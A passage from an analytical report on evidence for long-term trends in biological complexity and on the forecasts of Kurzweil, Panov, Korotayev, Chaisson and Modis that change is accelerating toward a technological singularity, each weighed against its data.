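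The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. The second study used the fractal dimension, which measures how deeply curves nest within curves. For a line on a surface, it can only lie between 1 and 2, so the 17-fold rise that Saunders and colleagues found would be impossible on this scale. Saunders and colleagues also stopped at the end of the Paleozoic, while the other study continued through the Mesozoic, when the average no longer rose. Including pairs from those later ages could hide an earlier bias. Neither difference fully explains the conflict over extinction, and someone would have to apply both measures to the same genera to resolve it.

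The strongest evidence for a driven trend comes from crustaceans, whose many limbs can be nearly identical, as in some brine shrimp, or as different as a lobster's claws and swimming legs. In *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008) measured limb differentiation in 66 orders and similar groups, then matched extinct Paleozoic groups with living relatives. The living group was more complex in 10 or 11 of 12 pairs, depending on which of five indices they used. If rises and falls were equally likely, 10 or more rises would occur about 2 percent of the time, and 11 or more about 0.3 percent.

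New crustacean groups also tended to have more types of limbs than the average at the time, and groups that died out had more limbs that duplicated one another. Adamowicz and colleagues call the trend "probably driven". However, the sample included only free-living crustaceans, and we would most expect losses in parasites. An adult *Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives inside crabs, has no limbs. Adamowicz also cautions, in Science 2.0's *Increased complexity*, that the trend doesn't describe the history of all life.

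The matched pairs compare Paleozoic animals with living ones, so they can't show when the change happened. John Cisne's 1974 study covers the timing in free-living aquatic arthropods, a wider group that includes crustaceans. McShea reports that their mean and maximum number of limb types rose over roughly the first half of the past 540 million years and then levelled off. The number of groups was still growing, so an upper limit is a more likely explanation for the levelling off than a lack of opportunities.

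Arthropod bodies have become more differentiated, but the origin and tempo of this trend remain poorly known, according to *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* (2025). The paper describes an early arthropod relative from the Burgess Shale in Canada, about 506 million years old, whose rear segments already formed a specialized region. Finding specialized regions this early suggests that part of the rise in differentiation came quickly, although biologists had long assumed a gradual rise from simple ancestors.

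### Cell types and the overall tally

The number of cell types is the closest measure of complexity as this report defines it, and it can be compared across all animals. James Valentine and colleagues made the best-known estimate in 1993. Because fossils almost never preserve cell types, they used living species that seemed to have changed little since their body plan first appeared, and plotted each species' count against the date of that body plan. The maximum rises over time, while the minimum stays at one cell type, which fits either kind of trend. Valentine and colleagues favored a passive one.

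McShea identified two problems with inferring past complexity from the cell types of living species. Biologists have studied vertebrates, especially humans, much more closely than sponges or worms, so they have probably recognized finer differences among vertebrate cells. The traditional human count was about 210 types, but in 2022 the Tabula Sapiens project used gene activity to distinguish more than 400. Living species may also have fewer cell types than their ancestors had. If so, the true maximum may have risen quickly early in animal history and barely changed since. The data therefore fit either this pattern or a steady climb.

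Results from other groups are mixed. McShea's survey found that snail shells gained extra ways to vary in their coiling, that the share of sponges that were modular rose, and that the share of coral genera that formed colonies fell. He concluded in 1996 that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism", partly because researchers could often see a trend in a group before they measured it and may have chosen the group for that reason. The crustacean study has since strengthened the case for driven trends within some groups of animals. Choosing groups at random would better test whether such trends are common, but it still would not show whether a backbone or a set of limbs represents the whole body.

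### Body size

Body size is much easier to measure in fossils than complexity, but larger animals aren't always more complex. A large jellyfish can have fewer kinds of parts than a small insect. Noel Heim and colleagues, in *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015), compiled the body sizes of 17,208 marine genera from the past 542 million years. Mean volume increased by a factor of 150 over that time. The maximum increased by a factor of more than 100,000, while the minimum fell by a factor of less than 10.

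Random drift from a small starting size could not reproduce this pattern, but lineages did not generally grow larger either. Most of the increase occurred because classes whose members were already large produced more genera than other classes. David Jablonski's *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) points out that McShea's definition of a driven trend excludes such differences in speciation and extinction. A mean can therefore rise for reasons other than random drift or a bias within lineages, so ruling out a passive trend does not show which of the alternatives is true.

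In 2009, Jonathan Payne and colleagues looked at the largest organisms over a much longer period. They found that maximum size had grown by 16 orders of magnitude since the earliest fossils, mostly in two jumps of similar magnitude. The first came about 1.9 billion years ago, after the origin of eukaryotic cells, and the second came between 600 and 450 million years ago, with large multicellular organisms. Maximum size hardly changed during the more than a billion years between them. Each jump came during or shortly after a rise in atmospheric oxygen.

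### The gaps between the main transitions

Premise 4 of the five-step argument is that the major steps have come faster and faster. The dates of life's main transitions test this directly, although all but the last are uncertain by hundreds of millions of years. The table gives two sets of dates, in billions of years. The firmer dates rest on fossils and chemical traces that few researchers dispute, so each transition must have happened by then. The earlier dates rely mainly on molecular clocks, which estimate age from genetic differences, and on faint signs of oxygen in old rocks.

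| Transition | Firmer date | Gap since previous | Earlier date | Gap since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.4 | | 4.2 | |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Eukaryotic cells | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Animals | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.0003 | 0.6 | 0.0003 | 0.8 |

The gaps between transitions show no clear trend with the firmer dates, except that the last gap is shorter. With the earlier dates, the gaps shrink slowly, each about 85 percent as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, the next transition would come nearly 700 million years from now. If the gaps had instead halved each time, starting at 1 billion years, the fourth would have lasted 125 million years.

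Eukaryotes are particularly hard to date because fossils from 1.6 billion years ago may belong to branches that died out before the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes. The oldest fossils that clearly belong to the surviving group are just over 1 billion years old, and using them changes the gaps on either side to about 1.4 and 0.5 billion years. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* uses the same five transitions and finds an average gap of 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion years depending on which eukaryote date is used. Four gaps are too few to rule out a mild acceleration, but they don't support a dramatic one. Lists that add events from human history look very different and have their own problems.

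### Why unlikely steps would be evenly spaced

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed an explanation for such spacing in 1983. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. If intelligent life usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence, since evolution and the aging of stars seemed unrelated. He concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that observers exist only on the rare planets where it evolved in time.

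Carter attributed the difficulty to one or more "hard steps", each with a small, constant chance of happening per year and an average waiting time longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose planets stay habitable for 6 billion years and two steps must happen in order, an easier one that takes 100 billion years on average and then a harder one that takes 10,000 billion. Both steps will happen in time on only about one planet in 56,000. On those planets, the easier step happens after about 2 billion years on average and the harder one about 2 billion years later, even though the harder step is only a hundredth as likely to happen in any given year.

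The difficulties cancel because within so short a period each step is about equally likely to occur at any moment. Requiring both to occur in the right order is like picking two random dates and putting the earlier one first. For n steps and a habitable period t_h, Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average date of step m as

m · t_h / (n + 1).

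This result means that we can't use the gaps between steps to tell which step was hardest. The economist Robin Hanson developed it in 1998 in *Must early life be easy?*, where he compared the rhythm it predicts with the history of life.

Gaps between hard steps are even only on average, though. With four hard steps in 5.7 billion years, the gaps would average 1.14 billion years with a standard deviation of about 0.93 billion, so a typical planet's history would look quite irregular. The gaps in the table are more regular than that, but this is weak evidence either way, because Hanson and Watson proposed rough evenness as one criterion for identifying a hard step. Anyone who uses that criterion to choose the candidates can't then count their spacing as a successful prediction.

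The formula also gives an estimate of the number of steps. Earth will probably become uninhabitable well before the Sun dies, so Watson takes t_h as about 5.7 billion years, with humans arriving 80 percent of the way through. The last step comes at n/(n + 1) of the period on average, which gives n = 4. But photosynthesis took about half a billion years to oxygenate the air, and eukaryotes took at least another billion to bring about the conditions that large animals needed. If Δ is the total time during which the next step was impossible, the average date of the last step becomes

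(n · t_h + Δ) / (n + 1).

If Δ is 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls to between two and three steps, including the origin of humans. Watson's preferred candidates for the other steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell.

### Whether life waited for oxygen

Daniel Mills and colleagues go further in their 2025 reassessment and propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had said it was hard to think of a reason our arrival should have been delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can easily give one, namely that the Earth could not have supported us for most of its history.

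Oxygen is their main example. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's level. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, or about 9 percent of Earth's history. Open fires need nearly 88 percent. Eukaryotes probably needed much less than 1 percent, but even that was unavailable until early photosynthesizers oxygenated the air between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago.

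Mills and colleagues must also explain why each step seems to have happened only once, since that is the main evidence that it was unlikely. They suggest that other origins may have left no trace. *Paulinella*, the amoeba that acquired photosynthesis independently of plants, has only three known photosynthetic species. If it had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that photosynthesis had been acquired in this way twice. The first success may also have prevented later ones. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began. These are reasonable possibilities, but evidence that has disappeared can't show that the events were common. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

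Their account explains why a transition didn't happen earlier better than it explains why it happened when it did. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for simple animals hundreds of millions of years before any appear in the fossil record. Experiments with yeast that grows in clusters suggest one possible reason for the delay. The clusters became larger with no oxygen or with 72 percent of today's level, but stayed near their original size at 27 percent, so a small amount of oxygen may have kept bodies small. It is unclear whether this applies to animals, whose single-celled ancestors probably had beating flagella that could have moved oxygenated water through a cluster. Humans also appeared about 400 million years after the air became suitable for them. Watson counts our origin as an unlikely step because he sees no fundamental obstacle to a technological species arising at any time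 in the past 500 million years.

Other planets could eventually provide a test. Watson predicts that oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life will be extremely rare, but if there are no hard steps, they should be common on long-lived inhabited planets.

The past gaps between transitions don't make another one imminent on either account. In Carter's model, the even spacing appears only because we look back from a planet where every step succeeded. A further hard step may not succeed, and its average waiting time would exceed the billion years or so that Earth has left. If Mills and colleagues are right, the next transition depends on whether some condition is still preventing it, and we can't infer that from the dates of earlier transitions.

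### The bias from tracing our own ancestry

Every entry in the table is there because it led to humans. Four of the five happened in our direct ancestors, and the other, photosynthesis, produced the oxygen we breathe. A list chosen this way will tend to show complexity rising even if evolution has no bias toward it.

Gould's random walk shows how strong the effect can be. In the earlier example, the most complex of about 22,000 lineages was roughly 400 steps above the minimum after 10,000 steps. If we trace that lineage backward, its ancestors seem to have climbed at a fairly steady rate, a net 4 steps for every 100 taken. But each ancestor was as likely to go down as up, and the climb appears only because we selected the lineage by where it ended.

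Horses are a real example, though of a trend in size rather than complexity. Bruce MacFadden's measurements showed little change in size for the first 35 million years, after which some lineages grew, some stayed the same and others shrank. Older drawings of horse evolution showed a smooth increase from a small forest animal to the modern horse. Only one genus survives, and it happens to be large. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had survived instead, the same family tree would have seemed to show little growth.

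The choice of lineage also affects which parts count as progress. A list that ends with humans tends to emphasize the brain. McShea notes that sabellid worms probably have more complex tentacles than their relatives, just as humans probably have more complex brains than their relatives, and that nobody has a common scale for comparing tentacles with brains.

Tracing a different species can also change the apparent pace. A list for honeybees would share the table's first four entries and then might continue with six legs, wings and colonies with sterile workers. Their ancestors probably had such colonies more than 80 million years ago. A list for oak trees would leave out animals and might end with flowers, which appeared more than 130 million years ago. Honeybees and oaks have been evolving for as long as we have, but neither list ends with a transition in the last million years.

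## The view that change is accelerating toward a datable turning point

The main transitions listed above end with *Homo sapiens*. Some writers continue the list through farming, writing and computers, find that the intervals keep shrinking, and believe they can date what comes next. Two forerunners relied less on data. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955) that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. He thought human minds were converging on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. He set no date and thought humanity might have millions of years to go. The American writer Terence McKenna predicted that "novelty" would reach its maximum on 21 December 2012. He held that it rises through ever shorter cycles, each 1/64 as long as the one before, a pattern he derived from the 64 figures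 of the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination. Nothing unusual happened on the predicted date.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) proposed a mechanism for the acceleration in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argues that each stage of evolution supplies the tools for the next, so the next stage takes less time. He treats biology and technology as one continuous process. In his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Technology then led the process because people can invent faster than DNA can change. In a passage published by Edge, he gives computer design as an example. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, but later engineers set a few high-level parameters and let computers work out twelve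 levels of intermediate design.

Kurzweil adds a financial feedback. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself grows. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but he expects a new one to replace it, in what he calls a paradigm shift, and continue the growth.

His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per inflation-adjusted dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in the series, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

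This is good evidence of accelerating growth in one technology, because calculations per second and dollars are definite units. Kurzweil extends the claim to technical progress in general, which has no such unit. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade. If the doubling time stayed at exactly ten years, the twenty-first century would contain nearly 15,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. Kurzweil's figure is 20,000 because he also expects the doubling time to shrink.

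He describes the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". But he also writes that growth rates will remain finite and that the break will seem abrupt only from our present, limited perspective, so its suddenness depends partly on the observer.

### The countdown chart and the date of 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots this history in a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. In one version, farming is at about 11,000 years on the horizontal axis and 6,100 on the vertical, because the next milestone, which includes writing and the wheel, came about 6,100 years later. On logarithmic axes, where each step is a factor of ten, the milestones lie close to a straight line running down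 toward the present.

Kurzweil printed several versions of the chart. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, could not reconstruct one of them because its source was obscure. Another, "Canonical Milestones", uses a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, who expects the growth of complexity to slow down. Modis consulted books on cosmology and human origins, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a museum timeline and a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist, among other sources. Kurzweil's version has 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Some combine several events, such as one that covers the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests.

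Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from his chapter on computing capacity, not from this chart. He expected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. He estimated annual spending at a trillion dollars, which would buy 10³⁵ at that price. He put the capacity of one human brain at 10¹⁶ and that of ten billion brains at 10²⁶, so the computers built in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. The date thus depends on the price of computing and his estimate for the brain, and the accuracy of the chart's milestones has no bearing on it.

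In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 and still predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s and expand their intelligence about a millionfold by 2045. He has since repeated both dates in interviews, but said that AI may need a few years beyond 2029 to match the best people at a few skills, such as writing screenplays.

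### Panov's list

Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a similar list independently. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, names 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950. They include the Cambrian explosion, the end of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools and the beginning of the Middle Ages. He fitted their dates to a simple rule:

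tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ.

Here tₙ is the date of revolution number n, counting the origin of life as number 0. T is the length of the whole period, about 4 billion years, and each phase is 1/α as long as the one before. Infinitely many phases therefore fit into a finite time ending at t*, as the shrinking doubling times of a hyperbola do. Panov's best fit was α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15.

With T set to exactly 4 billion years, the formula dates the first three revolutions after the origin of life to about 1.5 billion, 560 million and 210 million years ago. Panov's list dates them to 1.5 billion, 570 million and 235 million years ago. The agreement is worse for later revolutions. The formula dates the beginning of farming to about 30,000 years ago, while the list dates it to between 9,000 and 12,000 years ago.

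Panov called his list of biospheric revolutions a hypothesis, since there is no exact method for selecting them. He also warned that the formula only describes a pattern and should not be used for serious predictions about the far future. He still concluded that we live near the end of a cycle that has lasted four billion years.

Panov was more interested in extending the curve backward. If the chemistry that led to life was an earlier phase of the same process, it should have taken 2.67 times as long as the phase after it, or about 6.7 billion years. A more careful extrapolation gave him 5.5 billion. But he accepted an estimate that less than 0.2 billion years had been available for it on Earth. He kept the curve and proposed that the chemistry took place on older planets and that life or its ingredients then traveled here. Nobody can rule this out, but he needed this extra hypothesis because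 extending the curve by a single step gave a duration more than 25 times too long for the Earth. Anyone who extends the curve forward should expect errors of the same kind.

Korotayev credits Panov with a simple step that Kurzweil had missed. At a Moscow seminar in November 2003, Panov plotted milestones per year instead of the years between milestones. He divided 1 by each gap, so a gap of 6,100 years becomes a rate of 0.00016 milestones per year. The new graph contains the same information as Kurzweil's, but a rising rate is easier to compare with standard growth formulas.

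### Korotayev's fit

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term historical trends in Moscow, applied this step to the list that Kurzweil had taken from Modis. He looked for the singular date t* that would give the closest fit and found 2029. His formula for the rate y, in milestones per year, was

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003,

where t is the calendar year. Since 1.003 is almost 1, he simplified the formula to

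y = 2.054/(2029 − t).

This is the hyperbola x = C/(t* − t) from the first section, with the rate of milestones as x. Korotayev reports an R² of 0.999, where 1 would mean the curve explained all the variation. He illustrates the formula by rounding 2.054 to 2. For 1829, 200 years before the singular date, the formula then gives a rate of 2/200, or one milestone per century. For 29 CE it gives 2/2000, or one per millennium, and for two billion years ago it gives about one per billion years. The rate increases tenfold each time the remaining period becomes ten times shorter.

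The gap after each milestone is therefore about half the time left until 2029. The table compares several gaps in Modis's list with the values from the simplified formula.

| Milestone | Years to next milestone in the list | Years according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 2.0 billion | 1.9 billion |
| First mammals and dinosaurs | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
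| Farming | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Industrial Revolution | 125 | 124 |
| Transistor, DNA structure, nuclear energy | 45 | 38 |

The formula is wrong by a third or more for the mammals and the stone tools. Such errors barely affect the R² because Korotayev fitted the formula to logarithms, and the gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion. The R² of 0.999 shows that the formula gives gaps of roughly the right size throughout the list, but it doesn't show that the formula can date an event to within a few years.

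Panov's list gave a very similar result:

y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01,

with an R² of 0.9991. Korotayev had doubted both lists when he first saw them, and he still has many complaints about how their compilers chose, described and dated the milestones. The similarity of the two curves persuaded him to take them seriously. Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other, and the lists of sources Korotayev compared had nothing in common. Modis used sources in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 were works by Russian scientists or Russian translations. Only the origin of life has essentially the same name and date in both lists.

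This makes it unlikely that the curve results from one person's mistakes or one unreliable textbook, though both men could still have had similar habits when deciding what counts as a milestone. The agreement on the date is also less impressive than it looks, because Panov had used a different method on nearly the same data and obtained 2004, a date 23 years earlier than Korotayev's. Korotayev also mentions two other calculations. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams arrived at either 1921 or 2025, depending on the version, and in 2001 Sergey Grinchenko arrived at 1981.

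### Why the curve is not exponential

Kurzweil usually calls the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev argues that it is hyperbolic. Exponential growth appears as a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, but the milestone rates bend sharply upward on such a plot. They form a straight line only when the horizontal axis, the time left until the singular date, is also logarithmic, as expected for a hyperbola. Korotayev's updated analysis, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025), reports an R² of only 0.28 for the best exponential curve.

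An exponential fits so badly because a constant doubling time of ten years cannot describe even the past five centuries. If paradigm shifts came every five years in 2000 and their rate had always doubled every decade, the rate would have doubled 50 times since 1500. The gap between paradigm shifts in 1500 would then have been more than 5 million billion years, far longer than the age of the universe.

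Kurzweil could reply that he never claimed a constant doubling time, since his law is a double exponential. Korotayev doesn't report testing a double exponential, but it would probably fit poorly too. If its growth speeds up noticeably within decades, the curve is almost flat for the billions of years before that, whereas the milestone rates rise throughout.

The correction matters because only the hyperbola becomes infinite at a particular date. The milestones Kurzweil uses to illustrate his law therefore imply such a date, although the law does not. Korotayev finds it strange that Kurzweil missed this, since Kurzweil explains mathematical singularities with a diagram of a hyperbola only a few pages after the countdown chart.

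### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

Taken literally, Korotayev's formula predicts infinitely many milestones before 2029. The last one in Modis's list is dated 1995, 34 years before that limit. The next should have come in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, followed by one in late 2026 and another in 2027. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, reads curves of this kind as pointing to a crucial "polyfurcation", a branching into several possible futures, around the middle of this century.

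Korotayev, by contrast, interprets the date, around 2029, as a sign of an inflection, after which the pace of change will gradually slow. He thinks the slowdown began some decades ago, and he sees no reason to expect technology to accelerate by several orders of magnitude then. His main evidence is that world population had followed a hyperbola with almost the same singular date, but began to fall below it in the early 1970s as growth slowed. He expects the rate of milestones to slow in the same way.

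This would be only an analogy if population and milestones were unrelated, but Korotayev argues that they are connected. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the human population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the interval between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. If so, the rate of milestones is proportional to population. Let N be the population, n the number of revolutions so far, and k and C constants:

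1. Each revolution multiplies the population by α, so N = kαⁿ.
2. Population grows hyperbolically, so N = C/(t* − t).
3. Combining these gives n = constant − ln(t* − t)/ln α.
4. The rate of milestones is therefore n′ = 1/[ln α · (t* − t)], which is a hyperbola with the same singular date.

Korotayev attributes the accelerating pace of milestones to the feedback between population and invention in Kremer's model, described earlier. If he is right, the pace should stop accelerating once population growth slows.

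However, this argument concerns human population, and Korotayev's curve covers billions of years before there were any humans. If the same curve held then, something other than the number of inventors must have produced it, and we can't tell whether that cause would stop when population growth slows. Kurzweil also expects machines to do the inventing. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. If that happened, the number of people would no longer limit the number of inventions.

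The milestone lists also contain very little evidence of a slowdown. After the early 1970s, Modis's list has only one entry, dated 1995. Panov's also has only one, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, which he added in a Russian version. That event came 41 years after his previous milestone, slightly less than the 43 years given by Korotayev's formula for the list, so it shows no slowdown. The last gap in Modis's list is 45 years, compared with 38 from the formula for that list, but the formula is often wrong by more than that.

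Korotayev therefore has to look beyond the lists, to research that finds slower growth in the world economy and in technology over recent decades. He quotes David LePoire, another researcher on long-term trends, who lists the likely causes as costlier energy and limited natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics, and the need to spend more on protecting the environment. These are reasons to expect a slowdown whether or not the milestones follow a hyperbola. The curve itself implies only that such growth could not have continued past 2029.

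## The view that complexity rises without an exceptional next step

Korotayev accepts the long rise in complexity but expects a slowdown where others expect a break, and some other researchers also reject the prediction of a break. Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Harvard, believes that complexity has risen since the Big Bang, that the rise has sped up and that another great step is near, but he doesn't think the step will be special. Theodore Modis, who compiled the list of milestones that Kurzweil plotted, thinks such steps will soon become rarer.

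### Complexity as a flow of energy

In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, Chaisson (2014) wants a measure of complexity that works for stars and machines as well as animals. He rejects counts of genes and of part types, partly because an apple has about 57,000 genes and a human about 22,300. That comparison is a good reason not to count genes, but it has little bearing on counting kinds of cells. He instead uses energy rate density, the energy that passes through a system per second for each kilogram of its mass.

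Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, gives worked examples. The Sun emits 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so its energy rate density is 0.0002 watts per kilogram. An adult who eats 2,800 kilocalories a day uses about 136 watts, or roughly 2 watts per kilogram. Kilogram for kilogram, a person gets through 10,000 times as much energy as the Sun. His other values, from this paper and an earlier one, include:

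| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 0.1 to 1 |
| Animals | 0.5 to 10 |
| Human brain | 15 to 20 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Human society | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |

*A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012) also estimates how society's energy use has changed. Hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago used about 3 watts per kilogram of person, early farmers 10, the first industrial societies 50, and the richest countries today 200. By these estimates, energy use per kilogram doubled about every 170,000 years before farming, every 4,000 years between farming and industry, and every 100 years since then. The dates and values are rough, but the acceleration is far too large to be a rounding error, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones.

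Chaisson concludes that a technological singularity is "indeed near", but that it is "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities". He uses "singularity" to mean a major evolutionary milestone, such as the origin of life or of multicellular organisms. He considers it ordinary that something more complex should eventually supplant humans, as humans took precedence over reptiles. He doesn't predict whether machines will dominate, merge with or coexist with humans, because he thinks evolution depends too much on chance for such forecasts.

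His data support the acceleration better than they support his conclusion that the next milestone will be equal to the others, because energy rate density doesn't measure how significant a milestone is. That conclusion depends mostly on his perspective, since most things look ordinary over 14 billion years. A step no more significant than the origin of multicellular life could still be a catastrophe for the people who lived through it. It could also be more sudden than earlier steps, and he doesn't compare how sudden they were.

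### Why a jet outranks a brain

The entries at the bottom of the table are a problem for the measure. In a comment printed with Chaisson's 2012 chapter, Modis calls it the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity, but says nobody will accept that a jet engine is 1,000 times more complex than a mammal. Chaisson's power and weight figures for the 747, 110 megawatts and 180 tons, work out to about 610 watts per kilogram rather than 2,700, but that is still at least 30 times the figure for a brain. A 2,000-watt hair dryer weighing half a kilogram would score higher than the 747, at 4,000 watts per kilogram.

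Chaisson replies that the measure concerns complexity, not necessarily intelligence. He accepts that advanced aircraft are extraordinarily complex, since they contain computers and many other devices. He also points out that flying things, including insects, birds and aircraft, score high in every category, and suggests that operating in three dimensions may be inherently more complex. This might explain the jet's score, but not the hair dryer's. In the 2015 paper, he answers more generally that outliers are inevitable and that the overall trend matters more than any single value.

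Some outliers are very large, however. In *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*, Solis (2023) cites figures from Chaisson's own 2001 book that put the soil bacterium *Azotobacter* at 1,000 watts per kilogram, *E. coli* at 100, and the average plant at only 0.09. Solis also calls the argument circular because Chaisson never checks his measure against another one. When the measure ranks a computer chip above a brain, Chaisson concludes that the chip is more complex. According to a review of the same book in American Scientist (2001), order increases with energy flow only up to a point, after which the flow starts to tear a system apart. The values alone therefore can't establish that a brain is more complex than the Sun.

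Chaisson's value for society depends on what he counts as its mass. He divides the world's energy use by the mass of its people and leaves out their buildings and roads, although his value for a car includes the mass of its metal. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that everything humans have made and still use weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing by that mass instead would give society less than 0.02 watts per kilogram, which is lower than the value for the average plant.

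Efficiency gains are another problem for using energy rate density to measure complexity. Americans use less energy per person than they did in the 1970s, but few people would say that American society has become simpler. The measure is best understood as a record of how intensively systems use energy. Understood that way, it gives some support to premise 4 of the five-step argument, that the major steps come faster and faster, but very little to premise 2, that history moves toward greater complexity.

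### How Modis turns gaps into complexity

Modis begins with the dates of milestones. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, a paper first published in 2022, defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all 28 milestones on his list are equally important. If I is that importance and ΔTᵢ is the number of years between milestone i and the next, the complexity added by milestone i is

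ΔCᵢ = I/ΔTᵢ.

With I set to 1, this is the division that Panov used to find the rate of milestones, so what Modis calls complexity is the frequency of milestones. He doesn't count the parts of anything. Oddly, his definition also makes the complexity added by the steam engine depend on how soon afterwards somebody invented the radio.

Modis fits two curves to these values. He plots them against the milestone's number, n, instead of its date, because the recent milestones are too crowded to fit on an ordinary time axis:

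- Exponential: ΔC = a · e^(αn)
- Logistic: ΔC = Mα · e^u/(1 + e^u)², where u = α(n − n₀)

Here a, α, M and n₀ are constants. The second formula, the growth rate of a logistic curve, gives a bell-shaped curve that peaks at n₀. Long before the peak, e^u is tiny, so the denominator is almost 1 and the formula is nearly exponential. If the exponential doubles from each milestone to the next, the bell is 6 percent below it five milestones before the peak, 21 percent below at three, and 56 percent below at one.

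Modis puts the peak at about the 28th milestone, so the first 23 of his 27 values can hardly distinguish the curves. (The 28th has no value because its gap hasn't ended.) The choice depends on the most recent gaps, which are roughly 900, 320, 125, 50 and 45 years. Each of the first three reductions brings the gap down to about 40 percent of its previous length, but the last barely shortens it at all. As Modis says, the two curves describe the data about equally well except at the final point. One gap is a slender basis for choosing between two very different futures:

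| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The curve is exponential only when plotted against milestone number, so the name "exponential" is misleading. In calendar time it follows Panov's rule, and if the series continued, infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2022. Korotayev's fit to nearly the same list put that date at 2029. Modis is therefore testing an especially steep version of his opponents' view.

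Modis's equations imply that complexity, in the ordinary sense of the word, will keep growing but more slowly, although he describes this as a decline. Each future milestone still adds something, but the additions become smaller and further apart, so their total rises toward a ceiling.

### Why Modis expects a bell

Since the data barely distinguish the curves, the case for the logistic depends largely on Modis's general reasons for preferring it. His main reason, given in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, is that natural growth processes that look exponential always turn out to be S-curves. Chaisson partly agrees, and thinks his own rising curve is probably the sum of countless S-curves. But a sum of S-curves can keep rising for as long as new ones begin, and we can't tell when growth will end just from knowing that it must. Modis estimates that the growth still to come, measured from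 the "knee" of Kurzweil's curve, is only about ten times the growth already achieved. That rules out infinite growth, but a further tenfold increase is unlikely to disappoint most people who expect a transformation.

Modis also argues from physics, with the example of cream poured into coffee. At first the cream lies on top, and the arrangement is easy to describe. Halfway through mixing, the swirls would take a long time to describe. Once the two have mixed completely, the description is short again. Entropy, or disorder, rises throughout, but complexity rises and then falls. The example works well for a closed system, but the Earth is an open system that receives energy from the Sun, and Modis acknowledges that the history covered by his milestones belongs to an open system. Even if the analogy held, it wouldn't show whether complexity will peak in this century or a billion years from now.

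### Whether any of the five milestones occurred

Modis wrote in 2022 that none of the five milestones in the exponential column had occurred. He acknowledged that there had been many small milestones, but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy".

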